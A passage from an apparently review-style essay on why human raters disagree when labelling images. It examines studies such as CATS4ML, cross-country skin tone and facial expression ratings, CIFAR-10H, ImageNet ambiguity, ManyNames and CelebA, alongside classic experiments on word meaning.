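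The shares are not directly comparable because pictures probably vary much more than raters do. Parrish and colleagues do not report the variances or the coefficients, so readers cannot tell from the models how many percentage points separate Indian from American raters, or Task 1 from Task 2.

A national difference in what words mean would appear in the interactions, for example if Indian raters applied "coach" more broadly than Americans but "athlete" more narrowly. Adding the interactions lowered AIC by 10,428, the largest drop in the study, but over 300,000 judgements this corresponds to a reduction of only about 3.5% in the residual variance. Parrish and colleagues added all the interactions at once, so it is unclear which ones were responsible. An interaction between label and task could arise without any national difference. If the machine mostly predicted "yes" for "muffin" and "no"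 for "bird", and raters tended to follow it, the effect of Task 2 would differ between the two words. The models also had no random slopes, so one rater's unusual idea of a word could be mistaken for a national difference.

In the preprint, Parrish and colleagues say they did not interpret the interactions because the results would depend on which label served as the reference, and no label was a sensible choice. They acknowledge this as a limitation. But the choice of reference label changes only how the coefficients are expressed, not the predicted rate of "yes" for each combination of label, locale and task. A table of those rates would have addressed the study's question more directly than any of the model fits.

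### Why unique variance gives a different ranking

The 2024 version adds a variance partition, with these results:

| Factor | Unique variance |
|---|---|
| Task framing | 0.079 |
| Label identity | 0.057 |
| Rater locale | 0.010 |
| All three, including shared variance | 0.159 |

Task framing now ranks first, although it lowered AIC far less than label identity did. Parrish and colleagues do not discuss this conflict, which arises mainly because the two analyses use different outcome variables. The mixed-effects models predict whether a rater said "yes". The partition first predicts each answer ("yes", "no" or "unsure") from the rater's identity alone, then analyses the log loss, which measures how surprising the answer was under that prediction.

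Suppose a rater says "yes" 60% of the time, "no" 30% and "unsure" 10%. The log loss is 0.51 for a "yes", 1.20 for a "no" and 2.30 for an "unsure". The partition then shows whether locale, label and task can predict these losses.

Removing rater identity first also removes much of what locale and task could explain, because a rater's usual pattern of answers already includes any general effect of both. The log loss then depends only on how varied the rater's answers were. Suppose raters in one country answer "yes" 70% of the time, "no" 20% and "unsure" 10%, while raters in another answer "yes" 20%, "no" 70% and "unsure" 10%. The average log loss is 0.80 in both countries, so locale would explain nothing, even though the two groups answer very differently.

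The 0.079 for task framing therefore means that answers were more predictable in one task than in the other, which could happen just because raters used "unsure" less often in one of them. It does not mean that task framing changed 7.9% of the labels or caused 7.9% of the disagreement. Likewise, the 0.010 for locale is not evidence that raters in the three countries gave similar answers.

Much of the label figure could reflect variance between labels rather than disagreement among raters, as in the mixed-effects models. Most raters probably said "yes" more often than "no", so the many "no" answers for "muffin" and "chopsticks" would have a high log loss even when all the raters agreed.

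The three factors together explain 16% of the variation in log loss. Some of the remaining variation must come from differences between pictures with the same label, which the partition leaves out.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) also shows how the choice of outcome can change the apparent source of disagreement. When the standard was one correct answer for everyone, ambiguity was the main source of error that varied from item to item. When it was each annotator's own idea of the correct answer, stable differences between annotators explained most of the disagreement. The framework also has a separate term for variation within a person, which cannot be estimated from the CATS4ML data because no rater judged the same pair twice.

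### Recommendations for labelling projects

Parrish and colleagues make three recommendations, the first of which is to recruit raters from the communities that a classifier will affect. Fairness may be a good reason to do this, but the study provides little support for it. The raters were professionals in three countries, the overall pattern of answers in Task 1 was almost the same in each, and nobody tested whether labels from an affected community led to a better classifier.

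The second is to assume that every labelling task involves ambiguity and that no single "gold standard" can exist. The results for "coach" and "bird" are a good reason not to assume that a task is simple because the word is. But the claim is too strong to apply to every task, since raters reached a supermajority on 61.5% of pairs from a contest that rewarded difficult pictures, and on 92% of those for "chopsticks". Parrish and colleagues also suggest that labels for pornography or violence may be even more ambiguous, which is plausible, but their dataset contained no such material.

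The best-supported recommendation is the third, which is to measure ambiguity and track how it differs between rater pools, interfaces and labelling sessions. Raters answered "yes" to the same pairs noticeably more often in Task 2 than in Task 1, and a project that merged the two sets without comparing them would have missed this.

The public CATS4ML dataset originally contained only the combined result of five answers for each image-label pair. Parrish and colleagues promised to release the additional answers and their code. With the individual answers, other researchers could calculate the rate of "yes" for each label in each country, compare the two tasks on identical pairs, and check whether raters in Task 2 followed the machine's predictions. Separating the effect of the new question from the effect of the new raters would still require assigning raters to the two tasks at random.

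## Studies that give the same images to raters in different places

When raters in two countries label the same set of images, differences in their answers must come from the raters or the conditions they work under, rather than from differences between the images. Parrish and colleagues used this design in Task 1 of the CATS4ML study, where agreement between Indian and American raters was about as high as disagreement within each country allowed. Other researchers have used it for facial expressions, skin tone, household objects and harmful images, with mixed results.

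### What changes along with the country

Fixing the items does not isolate nationality or culture, because several other things change when a project moves to another country.

The most obvious difference between raters in different places is language. A Hungarian rater who judges "contentment" in translation is judging a slightly different word, and one who reads it in English may know it less well than a native speaker does. Pay differs too. Wong and colleagues report average hourly wages of $12 in Mexico City, $14 in Kuala Lumpur and $20 in Budapest for the same facial-expression task. Raters' familiarity with what a picture shows also varies with income as well as country, since a wealthy household in Lagos may have more kitchen equipment in common with a wealthy household in London than with a poor one nearby.

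Raters' training can change what they judge in an image. Before the skin tone study in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) tried out different kinds of expert. Photographers judged the skin in the picture and corrected for lighting, whereas dermatologists were more likely to estimate the tone of the skin under the person's clothes. If one country's raters had been photographers and another's dermatologists, the effect of training could have looked like a cultural difference.

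The company or platform that supplies the raters may matter as much as the country. In their chatbot safety study, Aroyo and colleagues recruited raters from two sources in both India and the United States. The table converts their published distances into the average number of safety questions, out of 24, on which two raters from the same group gave different answers about a conversation:

| Raters | Source 1 | Source 2 |
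|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| India | 1.6 | 2.9 |

Changing the source within the United States made about as much difference as switching from American to Indian raters within source 1. Source 2 had only 12 raters in each country, and Aroyo and colleagues did not find the overall difference between the sources statistically significant. But researchers who used source 1 in the United States and source 2 in India would have found a fourfold gap and might have attributed all of it to country.

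### Facial expressions in three cities

Wong and colleagues' International Replication dataset contains almost four million judgements of facial expressions in short videos, from raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. From a list of 30 emotions, raters ticked every one they saw in a video, or ticked "unsure". Each of the 31 boxes counts as a judgement, ticked or not, so the dataset records about 127,000 viewings of 38,499 videos. Each video had at most two raters per city.

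The table shows agreement for four of the labels. The last three columns give cross-replication reliability, with the normalised value in brackets:

| Label | Within Mexico City | Within Budapest | Within Kuala Lumpur | Mexico City and Budapest | Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | Budapest and Kuala Lumpur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.47 (0.91) | 0.49 (0.85) | 0.50 (0.85) |
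| Awe | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.08 (0.69) | 0.04 (0.21) | 0.06 (0.28) |
| Contentment | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.27 (0.85) | −0.03 (−0.06) | −0.01 (−0.04) |
| Neutral | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.15 (0.63) | 0.02 (0.06) | 0.03 (0.10) |

Raters in every city recognised sadness in much the same faces. For "awe", agreement between Mexico City and Budapest was only 0.08, but raters within each of those cities hardly agreed with each other either. Most of the disagreement was therefore between individuals, and the normalised agreement of 0.69 suggests that raters in the two cities had broadly similar ideas of which faces showed awe. Raters in Kuala Lumpur agreed with each other more, and their choices had less in common with the other cities' choices.

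Raters in different cities disagreed most about "contentment". Raters in Kuala Lumpur agreed well among themselves about which faces looked contented, but their choices matched those in Mexico City and Budapest no more often than chance. Malaysian raters might have a different idea of contentment, but they also matched the others at close to chance on "neutral", and it is harder to see why a culture would have its own idea of a face with no expression. A working rule within the Kuala Lumpur team, such as marking a faint smile as "neutral", could explain both results. Researchers could test this by checking whether the Kuala Lumpur raters chose "neutral" for the faces that the other raters called contented.

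Kuala Lumpur also had the highest internal agreement on all 31 labels. Its median agreement was 0.54, compared with 0.23 in Budapest and 0.17 in Mexico City. The gap was large for "contemplation", at 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur, 0.12 in Budapest and 0.05 in Mexico City. Such consistently higher agreement seems more likely to come from a difference in training, supervision or team size than from 31 separate cultural differences.

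Raters in the three cities did not rate identical sets of videos, so Wong and colleagues make too strong a claim when they attribute the variation in "contemplation" strictly to the raters. They base this claim on the samples, platform and task template being the same in each city. However, raters in Budapest rated 27,666 videos, those in Mexico City 22,955 and those in Kuala Lumpur 13,422. Given these totals, at most a third of the 38,499 videos can have ratings from all three cities, so some of the difference in internal agreement could come from the videos. The comparisons between cities are safer because two raters can only disagree about a video they both watched.

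The public file also identifies each video's raters only as "Rater 1" and "Rater 2", and these names do not refer to particular individuals. Researchers therefore cannot use it to fit a model with rater intercepts, or to check whether a few prolific raters produced the Kuala Lumpur result for "contentment".

In these data, the effect of location depends heavily on the label. For anger, fear, love, sadness and surprise, every pair of cities has a normalised value of about 0.8 or higher. Across all 31 labels, the median value is 0.86 for Mexico City and Budapest, 0.74 for Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur, and 0.48 for Budapest and Kuala Lumpur.

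### A fourth, international pool

Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, reanalysed just over 1,000 of the videos and added a pool of raters from around the world. They compared the whole set of emotions each rater had ticked. Agreement was 0.13 in the international pool, against 0.23, 0.25 and 0.50 in the three city pools. They attribute the disagreement to the raters' diverse backgrounds and recommend collecting labels from separate pools of similar people, then comparing the pools.

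The advice is sound, but the explanation is doubtful. If the international pool had been an equal mixture of the three city pools, two raters picked at random would have come from the same city a third of the time. Wong and colleagues' figures imply that such a mixture should reach an agreement of about 0.51 for "sadness" and 0.56 for "love", but the international pool reached only 0.22 and 0.32. Its raters may have come from places that differ far more than these three cities do, but they may also have been less careful or had less guidance, and low agreement in a mixed pool is not enough to separate these explanations.

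### Skin tone in five countries

To label skin tone, raters choose a point on a scale instead of deciding whether a word applies. Schumann and colleagues used the Monk Skin Tone scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). Its creator, Ellis Monk, co-authored the study and supplied the reference ratings. The main test set had 1,515 photographs of 19 people whose skin tones covered the whole scale. For each image, the team collected ratings from five trained raters in each of India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana.

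Raters within each country were very consistent. The intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the people photographed, ranged from 0.86 to 0.94. These figures are high partly because the 19 people varied so much in skin tone. With that much variation, even a correlation of 0.90 means that a single rating typically differs from the average rating for that person by about one shade.

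The ratings also differed significantly between countries, which Schumann and colleagues interpret as a sign that people in different regions have different mental models of the categories. The test does not measure how many shades apart the countries were. The differences cannot have been very large or all in one direction, because the median across all five countries was within one shade of Monk's rating for 18 of the 19 people. A mixed pool can therefore reproduce the scale as its creator intended, though his ratings are one person's judgement.

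A smaller study compared five professional photographers in India with five in the United States. All ten were fluent in English and did the task in it, so translation cannot explain any difference. For one person whom Monk had rated 6, the Indian photographers mostly chose shades from 3 to 5 and the Americans chose 5 to 7. But only three of the team's 36 such comparisons were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about two. Two of the three involved that same person. Schumann and colleagues rightly call this evidence only suggestive.

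They then collected ratings of 86,809 faces from Open Images, which also supplied the CATS4ML photographs. Agreement within countries was again high, from 0.88 to 0.91. The countries again differed significantly, but with so many faces even a trivial difference would be statistically significant.

Schumann and colleagues recommend at least two raters from each of five or more regions, particularly for badly lit images. This protects a dataset from the habits of raters in any single region. If developers know where a system will operate, the paper also suggests using raters from that region, but it presents the benefit of local knowledge as a hypothesis that needs more study.

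### Household objects and local knowledge

Local knowledge should matter most for everyday objects that look different around the world. Dollar Street contains about 38,000 photographs of household objects from 54 countries. The families who took the pictures also supplied the labels, so a photograph labelled "toilet paper" may show whatever the family uses for that purpose.

*Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023) tested whether raters from the same region as a family were more willing to accept the family's label. Ten annotators in South-East Asia first reviewed about 14,000 of the images and rejected the labels on 2,476. Raters in several countries then judged these disputed images. Those from the family's own region rejected the label 49.1% of the time, and those from elsewhere 46.8%. Gustafson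 and colleagues conclude that regional differences in how people understand the labels are not a significant source of variation in the dataset.

There is good evidence against a large, general advantage for local raters, who were slightly more likely than other raters to reject the label. The differences between labels were far larger, with raters rejecting 88.4% of the disputed "toilet paper" labels but only 10.0% of the "medication" labels. Most of that gap, though, is variance between labels rather than disagreement between raters.

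The test has several weaknesses as a measure of locale. "Region" means roughly a whole continent, so an Indian rater counts as local for a photograph from the Philippines. The article mentions 79 raters in six countries, but its appendix lists 44 raters in India, Nigeria, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, with one rater from each country judging each image. The 12,507 answers come to about five per image, which fits the appendix. If the appendix is right, no rater was local to the European photographs.

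The choice of images could also hide a local advantage. Raters in South-East Asia picked out the disputed images, and Asia supplied more photographs than any other region. If people across Asia tend to share objections to a label, this selection would raise the rejection rate among raters counted as local for those photographs. The selection also left out every label that the first group accepted but people elsewhere might have rejected. The two percentages are averages over all the labels, so opposite differences on particular labels could cancel out.

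### Harm in generated images

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) compared raters by gender, age and ethnicity rather than by country. Its dataset, DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation), contains 1,000 pairs of a text prompt and the image it produced, taken from a contest to find innocent-looking prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. The team favoured pairs that trained safety raters had already disagreed on, so DIVE probably contains more disagreement than ordinary generated images would.

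The DIVE team recruited raters through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups gave 30 combinations, and the team recruited 23 to 25 people for each. After quality checks, 637 raters remained. Each rater judged about 50 pairs, and each pair was rated by people from 20 to 30 of the combinations. All raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom and were fluent in English. DIVE can therefore show how people in similar settings differ, but it cannot show an effect of country.

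The groups are also broad. The "South Asian" group included South-East Asian raters, and the "East Asian" group included Middle Eastern ones.

Raters scored each pair on two five-point scales, one for how harmful they found it themselves and one for how harmful others would find it. The table shows the chance that a rater from the first group gives a higher score than one from the second, where 50% means no difference:

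| Groups | Harmful to the rater | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 55% | 52% |
| Black and White raters | 57% | 53% |
| Generation Z (18–27) and Generation X (44 and over) | 50.3% | 50.2% |

All of these differences are statistically significant, including the negligible one for age, because the dataset has almost 32,000 responses. They are smaller when raters estimate what others would think. The wording of the question therefore affects how much groups appear to disagree, even when the raters and images stay the same.

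Rastogi and colleagues also measured each group's cohesion by dividing agreement within the group by agreement between its members and everyone else. A value above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. Black raters scored 1.12, Black millennials 1.30 and Black members of Generation Z 1.39. Only these three groups' scores stayed significant after a correction for the number of tests.

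In the published results, only ten of the 31 two-way intersections of groups are more cohesive than both of the groups they combine. The article's conclusion that intersections are more cohesive than the broader groups therefore holds for young Black raters but not in general. The East Asian and Latinx groups within Generation X each scored 0.83, so their members agreed with outsiders more than with each other.

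Modest average differences can still change some decisions. The team simulated an ordinary safety check, in which five ratings decide whether a pair is harmful, and drew all five raters either from one group or from outside it. South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 of the 450 pairs in the "bias" category that raters from outside the group would probably have passed. That is about 6% of the category, which could matter to a company that relies on one small panel. The decision would usually be the same for the other pairs.

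### What a group average says about one rater

A real difference between group averages may still predict little about any individual. In DIVE, guessing that a Black rater scored a pair higher than a White rater did would be right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. If the scores were normally distributed, that difference would account for about 1.5% of the variance in the two groups' scores, and the difference between women and men would account for less than 1%.

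A rater's location can be much more informative for some labels than for others. Two raters in Kuala Lumpur usually agreed about which faces showed contentment, while a rater there and one in Mexico City did not. Knowing the city would therefore help a great deal in predicting answers about contentment, but hardly at all for "sadness".

Researchers have tested predictions for individual raters more directly, but the two main examples here use text, not images. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski and colleagues trained a language model to predict each person's rating from the text and a description of that person. According to the summary in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025), the trained model outperformed models given only the text, but the demographic information did not account for the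 improvement.

Xu and colleagues had more success with a model that contains several small networks, called experts. For each rating, the model selects two or three experts based on the text, the rater's demographic group and a learned profile of that rater. They tested it on five datasets covering toxicity, offensiveness, politeness, chatbot safety and conversations between doctors and patients. It was the most accurate for every demographic group on toxicity and for most groups on offensiveness. On chatbot safety, where demographic factors predicted the ratings only weakly, it did worse than a language model without this structure.

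These results do not show that group membership is enough to predict a new rater's answers, because the model also learned about individual raters. Although the test texts were new, rater overlap between training and testing was at least 85% in four of the five datasets. The Toxicity dataset is a harder test because the overlap was only 40%, and the model's success there suggests that demographic information can help when there is enough of it. Toxicity had more than 17,000 raters, whereas CATS4ML had 97.

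A comparable test for images would hide all the answers of some raters, predict them from the image-label pair alone, and then check how much adding the raters' locale improves the predictions. Unlike a significance test, this would directly measure how much knowing where a new rater works helps predict that person's answers.

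## Studies with many labels per image and experiments on word meaning

The cross-country studies mostly collected only a few answers per image from each place. Dozens of answers give a better estimate of how people divide over an image. With 51 raters, the margin of error on an even split is about 14 percentage points, compared with 25 points for 15 raters. Fifty-one raters are enough to distinguish an image that divides people from one that a single careless rater got wrong.

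A blurred picture, a vague word and firm differences between raters can all produce the same count of divided answers, so the count alone does not show why raters disagreed. To find the cause, researchers have to change one thing at a time, by showing a sharper picture, trying a different word on the same picture, or asking the same person again.

### CIFAR-10H

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten categories such as bird, cat and truck. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) had people categorise all 10,000 of its test images. Each participant saw 200 images, 20 from each category, and labelled each by clicking one of the ten category names arranged around it. The team excluded 14 people who failed checks with obvious images. The other 2,557 gave 511,400 answers, about 51 per image. These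 answers make up the CIFAR-10H dataset.

Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are so small. They note that people make very few errors on sharp photographs when the categories don't overlap, so a modest number of answers would reveal little. They also wanted images close to the boundary between two categories. Disagreement in CIFAR-10H should therefore concentrate on pictures that are hard to make out. Raters who split between "deer" and "horse" on a blurry image probably have the same idea of both animals but cannot see which one it shows. Raters also had no "unsure" button, so some of the disagreement must come from guessing.

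The purpose was to train classifiers on the full spread of answers instead of a single label. If 40 people choose "cat" and 10 choose "dog", the classifier learns to give "cat" a probability of 80%. Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of classifier both ways. Using the full spread raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of pictures less similar to the training images, where, for example, zebras counted as horses. The classifiers trained on human answers were also much less confident when they were wrong.

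Some of this improvement could come from any training that discourages certainty. Peterson and colleagues tested this with two alternatives. One, called mixup, blends pairs of images and their labels automatically and needs no human answers. The other gives every image in a category the same human spread, averaged over the category. The table shows how far four of the classifiers' predictions were from people's answers, measured by cross-entropy (lower is better):

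| Classifier | Single labels | Mixup | Human answers, averaged by category | Human answers for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet preact | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| VGG | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| DenseNet | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| PyramidNet | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

The category averages produced 60% to 74% of the improvement that the answers for each image did. So most of the improvement comes from knowing that people confuse cats with dogs more than with trucks, and the rest comes from knowing which cats are confusing. On a newer set of photographs, scored against the official labels, the category averages did about as well as the answers for each image.

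These results also date from 2019 and come from classifiers trained on only 9,000 images at a time. The best classifiers that year were already nearly perfect on CIFAR-10, so a one-point gain at 84% accuracy is weak evidence that human answers would improve a leading classifier, then or now. CIFAR-10H is more useful as a record of which pictures people find unclear.

### How much of ImageNet is ambiguous

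ImageNet is a much larger collection, with photographs in 1,000 categories. Developers test classifiers on its 50,000 validation images, each with one official label. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Trivial or Impossible* that about 9% of these images are ambiguous. They wanted to know whether ambiguity explained why some classifiers succeed on images that others get wrong.

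The data came from an earlier search for labelling errors, in which software flagged 5,440 validation images as possibly mislabelled and five crowd workers checked each one. At least one worker disagreed with the others on 4,424 images, or 8.8% of the 50,000 in the validation set.

The calculation treats the other 44,560 images as unambiguous, although the five workers never saw them. If the workers had disagreed on 5% of those, the total would be 13%. On the other hand, one dissenter in five is weak evidence that an image is ambiguous. If five people each press the wrong button 2% of the time, at least one will dissent on about 10% of clear images.

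Meding and colleagues also had four people classify images under controlled conditions, without using software to choose the difficult ones. The four people disagreed about 94 of the 607 images on which classifiers differed, or 15%. The method based on flagged images gives 9% for the same type of image. Their conclusion that ambiguity affects only a small fraction of these images is fair, but 9% is probably too low.

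Other estimates instead count photographs that show several objects from ImageNet's list. A picture of a desk with a keyboard, a monitor and a mouse has several correct labels, so raters can choose different ones without disagreeing about what it shows. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 15% to 21% of images are of this kind. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) reports about 16% from one set of corrected labels, compared with 30% in an earlier team's sample of 1,000 images.

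Projects to correct the labels have also disagreed with one another. Kisel and colleagues compared several that had re-examined the validation images. At least two projects had checked 57% of the images, and 58% of those (33% of the whole set) had the same label from every project that checked them. The projects used different methods and interpreted the category definitions differently, so this is partly disagreement about the task.

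### Unclear pictures and unclear words

A few of ImageNet's animal categories show the difference between an unclear picture and an unclear word. Kisel and colleagues hired an expert to relabel the validation images for "weasel", "mink", "polecat" and "black-footed ferret". For "mink", 68% of the official labels were correct, and the expert could not decide on another 30% because the animal was too far away or its distinctive features were hidden, a problem that a better photograph would solve.

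A better photograph would help less with "weasel", for which only 44% of the labels were correct. ImageNet takes its definitions from WordNet, a database of English words, which describes a weasel as a small carnivorous mammal with short legs and a long body and neck. That description also fits minks, polecats and ferrets. In British English, "weasel" refers to a few small species, while Americans may use it for the whole family. An American and a British rater could therefore both know an animal's species and still disagree about whether to call it a weasel.

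*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) points out that some categories, such as "sunglasses" and "sunglass", separate essentially identical groups of images. Kisel and colleagues add "laptop" and "notebook", which people now use interchangeably. In total they list 151 of the 1,000 categories as overlapping with another in some way. Raters who judge one word at a time would accept both words in a pair like "laptop" and "notebook". *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that on over 70% of images, annotators chose another label at least half as often as the official one.

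### ManyNames

Researchers can find out which names people use for the same object by letting them choose their own words. Silberer, Zarrieß and Boleda (2020), in *Object Naming in Language and Vision*, drew a box around one object in each of about 25,000 photographs and asked 36 people per object for the first name that came to mind. In the resulting dataset, ManyNames, each object had on average 2.9 names, not counting those that only one person gave, and on average 75% of people gave the object's most common name.

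Part of this variation was an artefact of the boxes. A box around a jacket also contains most of the person wearing it, so one participant may write "jacket" and another "man". In a follow-up, Silberer, Zarrieß and colleagues (2020), in *Humans Meet Models on Object Naming*, asked three new workers per object whether each name was adequate and whether it referred to the same thing as the most common name. Removing the names that failed reduced the average to 2.2:

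| Kind of object | Names per object, before | Names per object, after | Share giving the top name, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 3.3 | 65% |
| Clothing | 3.2 | 2.4 | 77% |
| Food | 2.9 | 2.4 | 80% |
| Vehicles | 2.4 | 2.1 | 79% |
| Household objects | 3.1 | 2.1 | 81% |
| Buildings | 3.0 | 2.1 | 83% |
| Animals and plants | 1.5 | 1.3 | 95% |

People have the most names because each person belongs to many categories at once, as when the same woman is also a skier and an athlete. *Woman or tennis player?*, an analysis of object names for realistic photographs, found that names vary more when an object is less typical of its most common name and more typical of the second most common.

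Different names do not necessarily mean disagreement, however. Free naming measures which word people prefer, not all the words they would accept in an image-label task. For one photograph of a duck, 33 people wrote "duck" and 3 wrote "bird". For another, 27 wrote "bird" and 8 wrote "duck". If asked whether "bird" applied, nearly everyone would probably have said yes both times.

The follow-up is closer to an image-label task, because the workers judged names that other people had suggested. All three workers considered 52% of the less common names perfectly adequate, such as "bird" for a duck. At least one worker had doubts about each of the other 48%, often because the name belonged to a different object in the box.

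People sometimes give an object different names because they disagree about what it is. Silberer and colleagues give the example of a piece of furniture that 16 people called a bed, 6 a bench and 5 a crib. They also found names that describe different aspects of one thing, such as "toast" and "dessert" for the same plate of food. A rater could accept both words if they think of dessert as a course, but might reject one if they think of it as a type of sweet dish.

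The names people give to objects also depend on their language. *The Impact of Familiarity on Naming Variation* (2023) describes a Mandarin version of ManyNames with about 20 names for each of 1,319 images. For one picture, some English speakers wrote "ball", but no Mandarin speaker did, and some wrote "acrobatics". The study proposes that familiarity with an object can either increase variation, by giving people more words for it, or reduce variation, by making them settle on one, and it found evidence of both. Raters therefore don't necessarily agree more about things they know well.

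### Face attributes in CelebA

"Oval face" has no obvious competing name, but it is still a difficult label because there is no agreed point at which a face stops being oval. It is one of 40 yes-or-no attributes in CelebA, a public collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), two annotators independently judged all 40 attributes on the same 1,000 images.

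The two annotators differed on only three images for "eyeglasses", all borderline cases. Only 12 of the 40 attributes reached 95% agreement. For "high cheekbones", "pointy nose" and "oval face", the annotators agreed about as often as they would have by chance. The photographs were the same for every attribute, so poor image quality cannot explain why "oval face" did so much worse than "eyeglasses". The difference must come from the words or from what the annotators took them to mean.

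Two annotators are too few to show whether they had different thresholds or different ideas of a pointy nose. If one only required a more pointed nose than the other, they might still have ranked the faces in the same order. A third and fourth annotator, or a scale instead of a yes-or-no answer, would have shown which explanation was right.

The study also found many wrong labels for an attribute whose meaning was clear. The annotators agreed on more than 95% of images for "no beard", yet an audit estimated that around 40% of the CelebA entries that marked this attribute as absent, implying a beard, were wrong. Better checking would fix these errors but would do little for "oval face", since a second checker would be no more likely to agree with the first. The 85% overall accuracy that *MAAD-Face* (2020) reports for CelebA's labels therefore combines mistakes with differences of opinion.

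### Cups, pumpkins and penguins

In *The Boundaries of Words and Their Meanings* (1973), the linguist William Labov showed people line drawings of cup-like containers, ranging from as wide as they were deep to two and a half times as wide. As the containers became wider, fewer people said "cup" and more said "bowl", but there was no width at which everyone switched. When Labov asked people to imagine the container full of mashed potatoes, they began to say "bowl" at narrower widths.

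The drawings were clear, so people disagreed about where the boundary between two words lay. The mashed potatoes also moved that boundary, although the container stayed the same. A photograph always has a context, so raters may judge the same object differently on a dinner table and on a shelf.

In *Natural Categories: Well Defined or Fuzzy Sets?* (1978), Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg studied category judgments without using pictures. They asked 30 people whether various things belonged to particular categories, then asked them again some weeks later. Participants changed fewer than 3% of their answers about obvious members and obvious non-members, but 22% of their answers about intermediate cases.

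Three of the intermediate cases are often cited. All three split the group almost evenly, but they differ in how many people changed their minds:

| Question | Yes | No | Changed their answer | Expected changes if everyone wavered | Stable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a stroke a disease? | 16 | 14 | 11 | 15 | 26% |
| Is a pumpkin a fruit? | 16 | 14 | 8 | 15 | 46% |
| Is a leech an insect? | 13 | 17 | 3 | 15 | 80% |

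The last two columns are new calculations. If all 30 people had the same 53% chance of saying "yes" each time, about 15 would change their answers between the two occasions, whereas none would if they all had firm opinions. The stable share estimates how much of the variance in answers comes from lasting differences between people. It is one minus the ratio of actual changes to the number expected if everyone had the same chance of saying "yes". It was about a quarter for strokes and four fifths for leeches, although the two questions would have looked equally divisive in a single survey. These estimates are rough because they come from only 30 people.

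Participants with firm but opposing opinions about whether a leech is an insect may still share the same concept of an insect. Some may not have known that a leech is a worm. Teaching them this could resolve the disagreement, but biology can't determine whether a pumpkin counts as a fruit in the kitchen.

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Martí, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count how many versions of a concept people hold. They asked participants how similar various animals were to each other and which features the animals had, and did the same for politicians. They then grouped people who gave similar patterns of answers. They estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different meanings. Participants also greatly overestimated how many other people shared their answers.

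If that is right, raters are poor judges of what others will say, yet the bird-or-bicycle contest in effect asked them to predict each other's answers. A rater who thinks a toy duck is obviously a bird may not expect anyone to disagree.

The number of versions of a concept is a weaker guide to how often people disagree over pictures. Two people can differ about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale, or whether penguins are heavy, and still both call every penguin a bird. In ManyNames, 95% of people gave the same name to an animal or plant, which would be surprising if different concepts usually led to different labels. Differences in concepts probably affect labels most for objects near the edge of a category.

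### Painted, roasted and skeletal birds

In the CATS4ML study, raters reached no supermajority on 52% of the pairs for "bird". The ManyNames result makes it unlikely that "bird" is simply a vague word. Most animals in ManyNames were living creatures in ordinary photographs, whereas CATS4ML contestants searched for pictures that would fool a classifier.

Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) describe such pictures in *Perspective*. They took photographs from Open Images for the same 23 labels, used software to find likely oddities, and had people check 10,000 of them. In a sample of 220 that people judged atypical, 60% showed the object in an unusual setting, 36% showed it in an unusual medium, such as a drawing, and 29% showed an object with an unusual shape or other attributes. One "bird" image showed a hand holding a photograph in which two children partly hid the bird.

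These categories are open to dispute. Six researchers settled the coding scheme through discussion, so there is no figure for how well they agreed independently. When Meding and colleagues asked eight people whether the objects in 300 ImageNet photographs were presented unusually, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.33.

The experiments on word meaning suggest that raters disagree about unusual images of birds for different reasons. Robins are among the most typical birds, so a painting of a robin is not a borderline bird in the way that a pumpkin is a borderline fruit. Raters differ only over whether a depiction counts, and an instruction could settle that.

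A whole roast chicken is more like Labov's container of mashed potatoes. The plate and the vegetables suggest food, and "chicken" or "dinner" is a better name than "bird". Some raters will reject "bird" because a better word comes to mind, even though they would agree that a chicken is a bird. Others will reject it because they think a cooked chicken is no longer a bird.

A bird's skeleton has the shape of a bird, but it has no feathers and cannot fly. A rater who thinks of a bird as a biological kind has good reason to label the skeleton a bird, while one who thinks of a living, feathered animal has good reason to hesitate. Differences between people's concepts are most likely to affect the label in cases like this. Individual raters may also waver most in these cases, as McCloskey and Glucksberg's participants did over whether a stroke is a disease.

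These explanations are plausible but untested for pictures of birds, since no CATS4ML rater judged the same pair twice. They predict different results for repeated judgments. If disagreement over paintings comes from how raters understand the task, people who reject a painted robin should keep rejecting it until the instructions say that paintings count, whereas many raters should change their answers about the skeleton under the same instructions if it is a borderline case.

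### Shared judgement, private taste and noise

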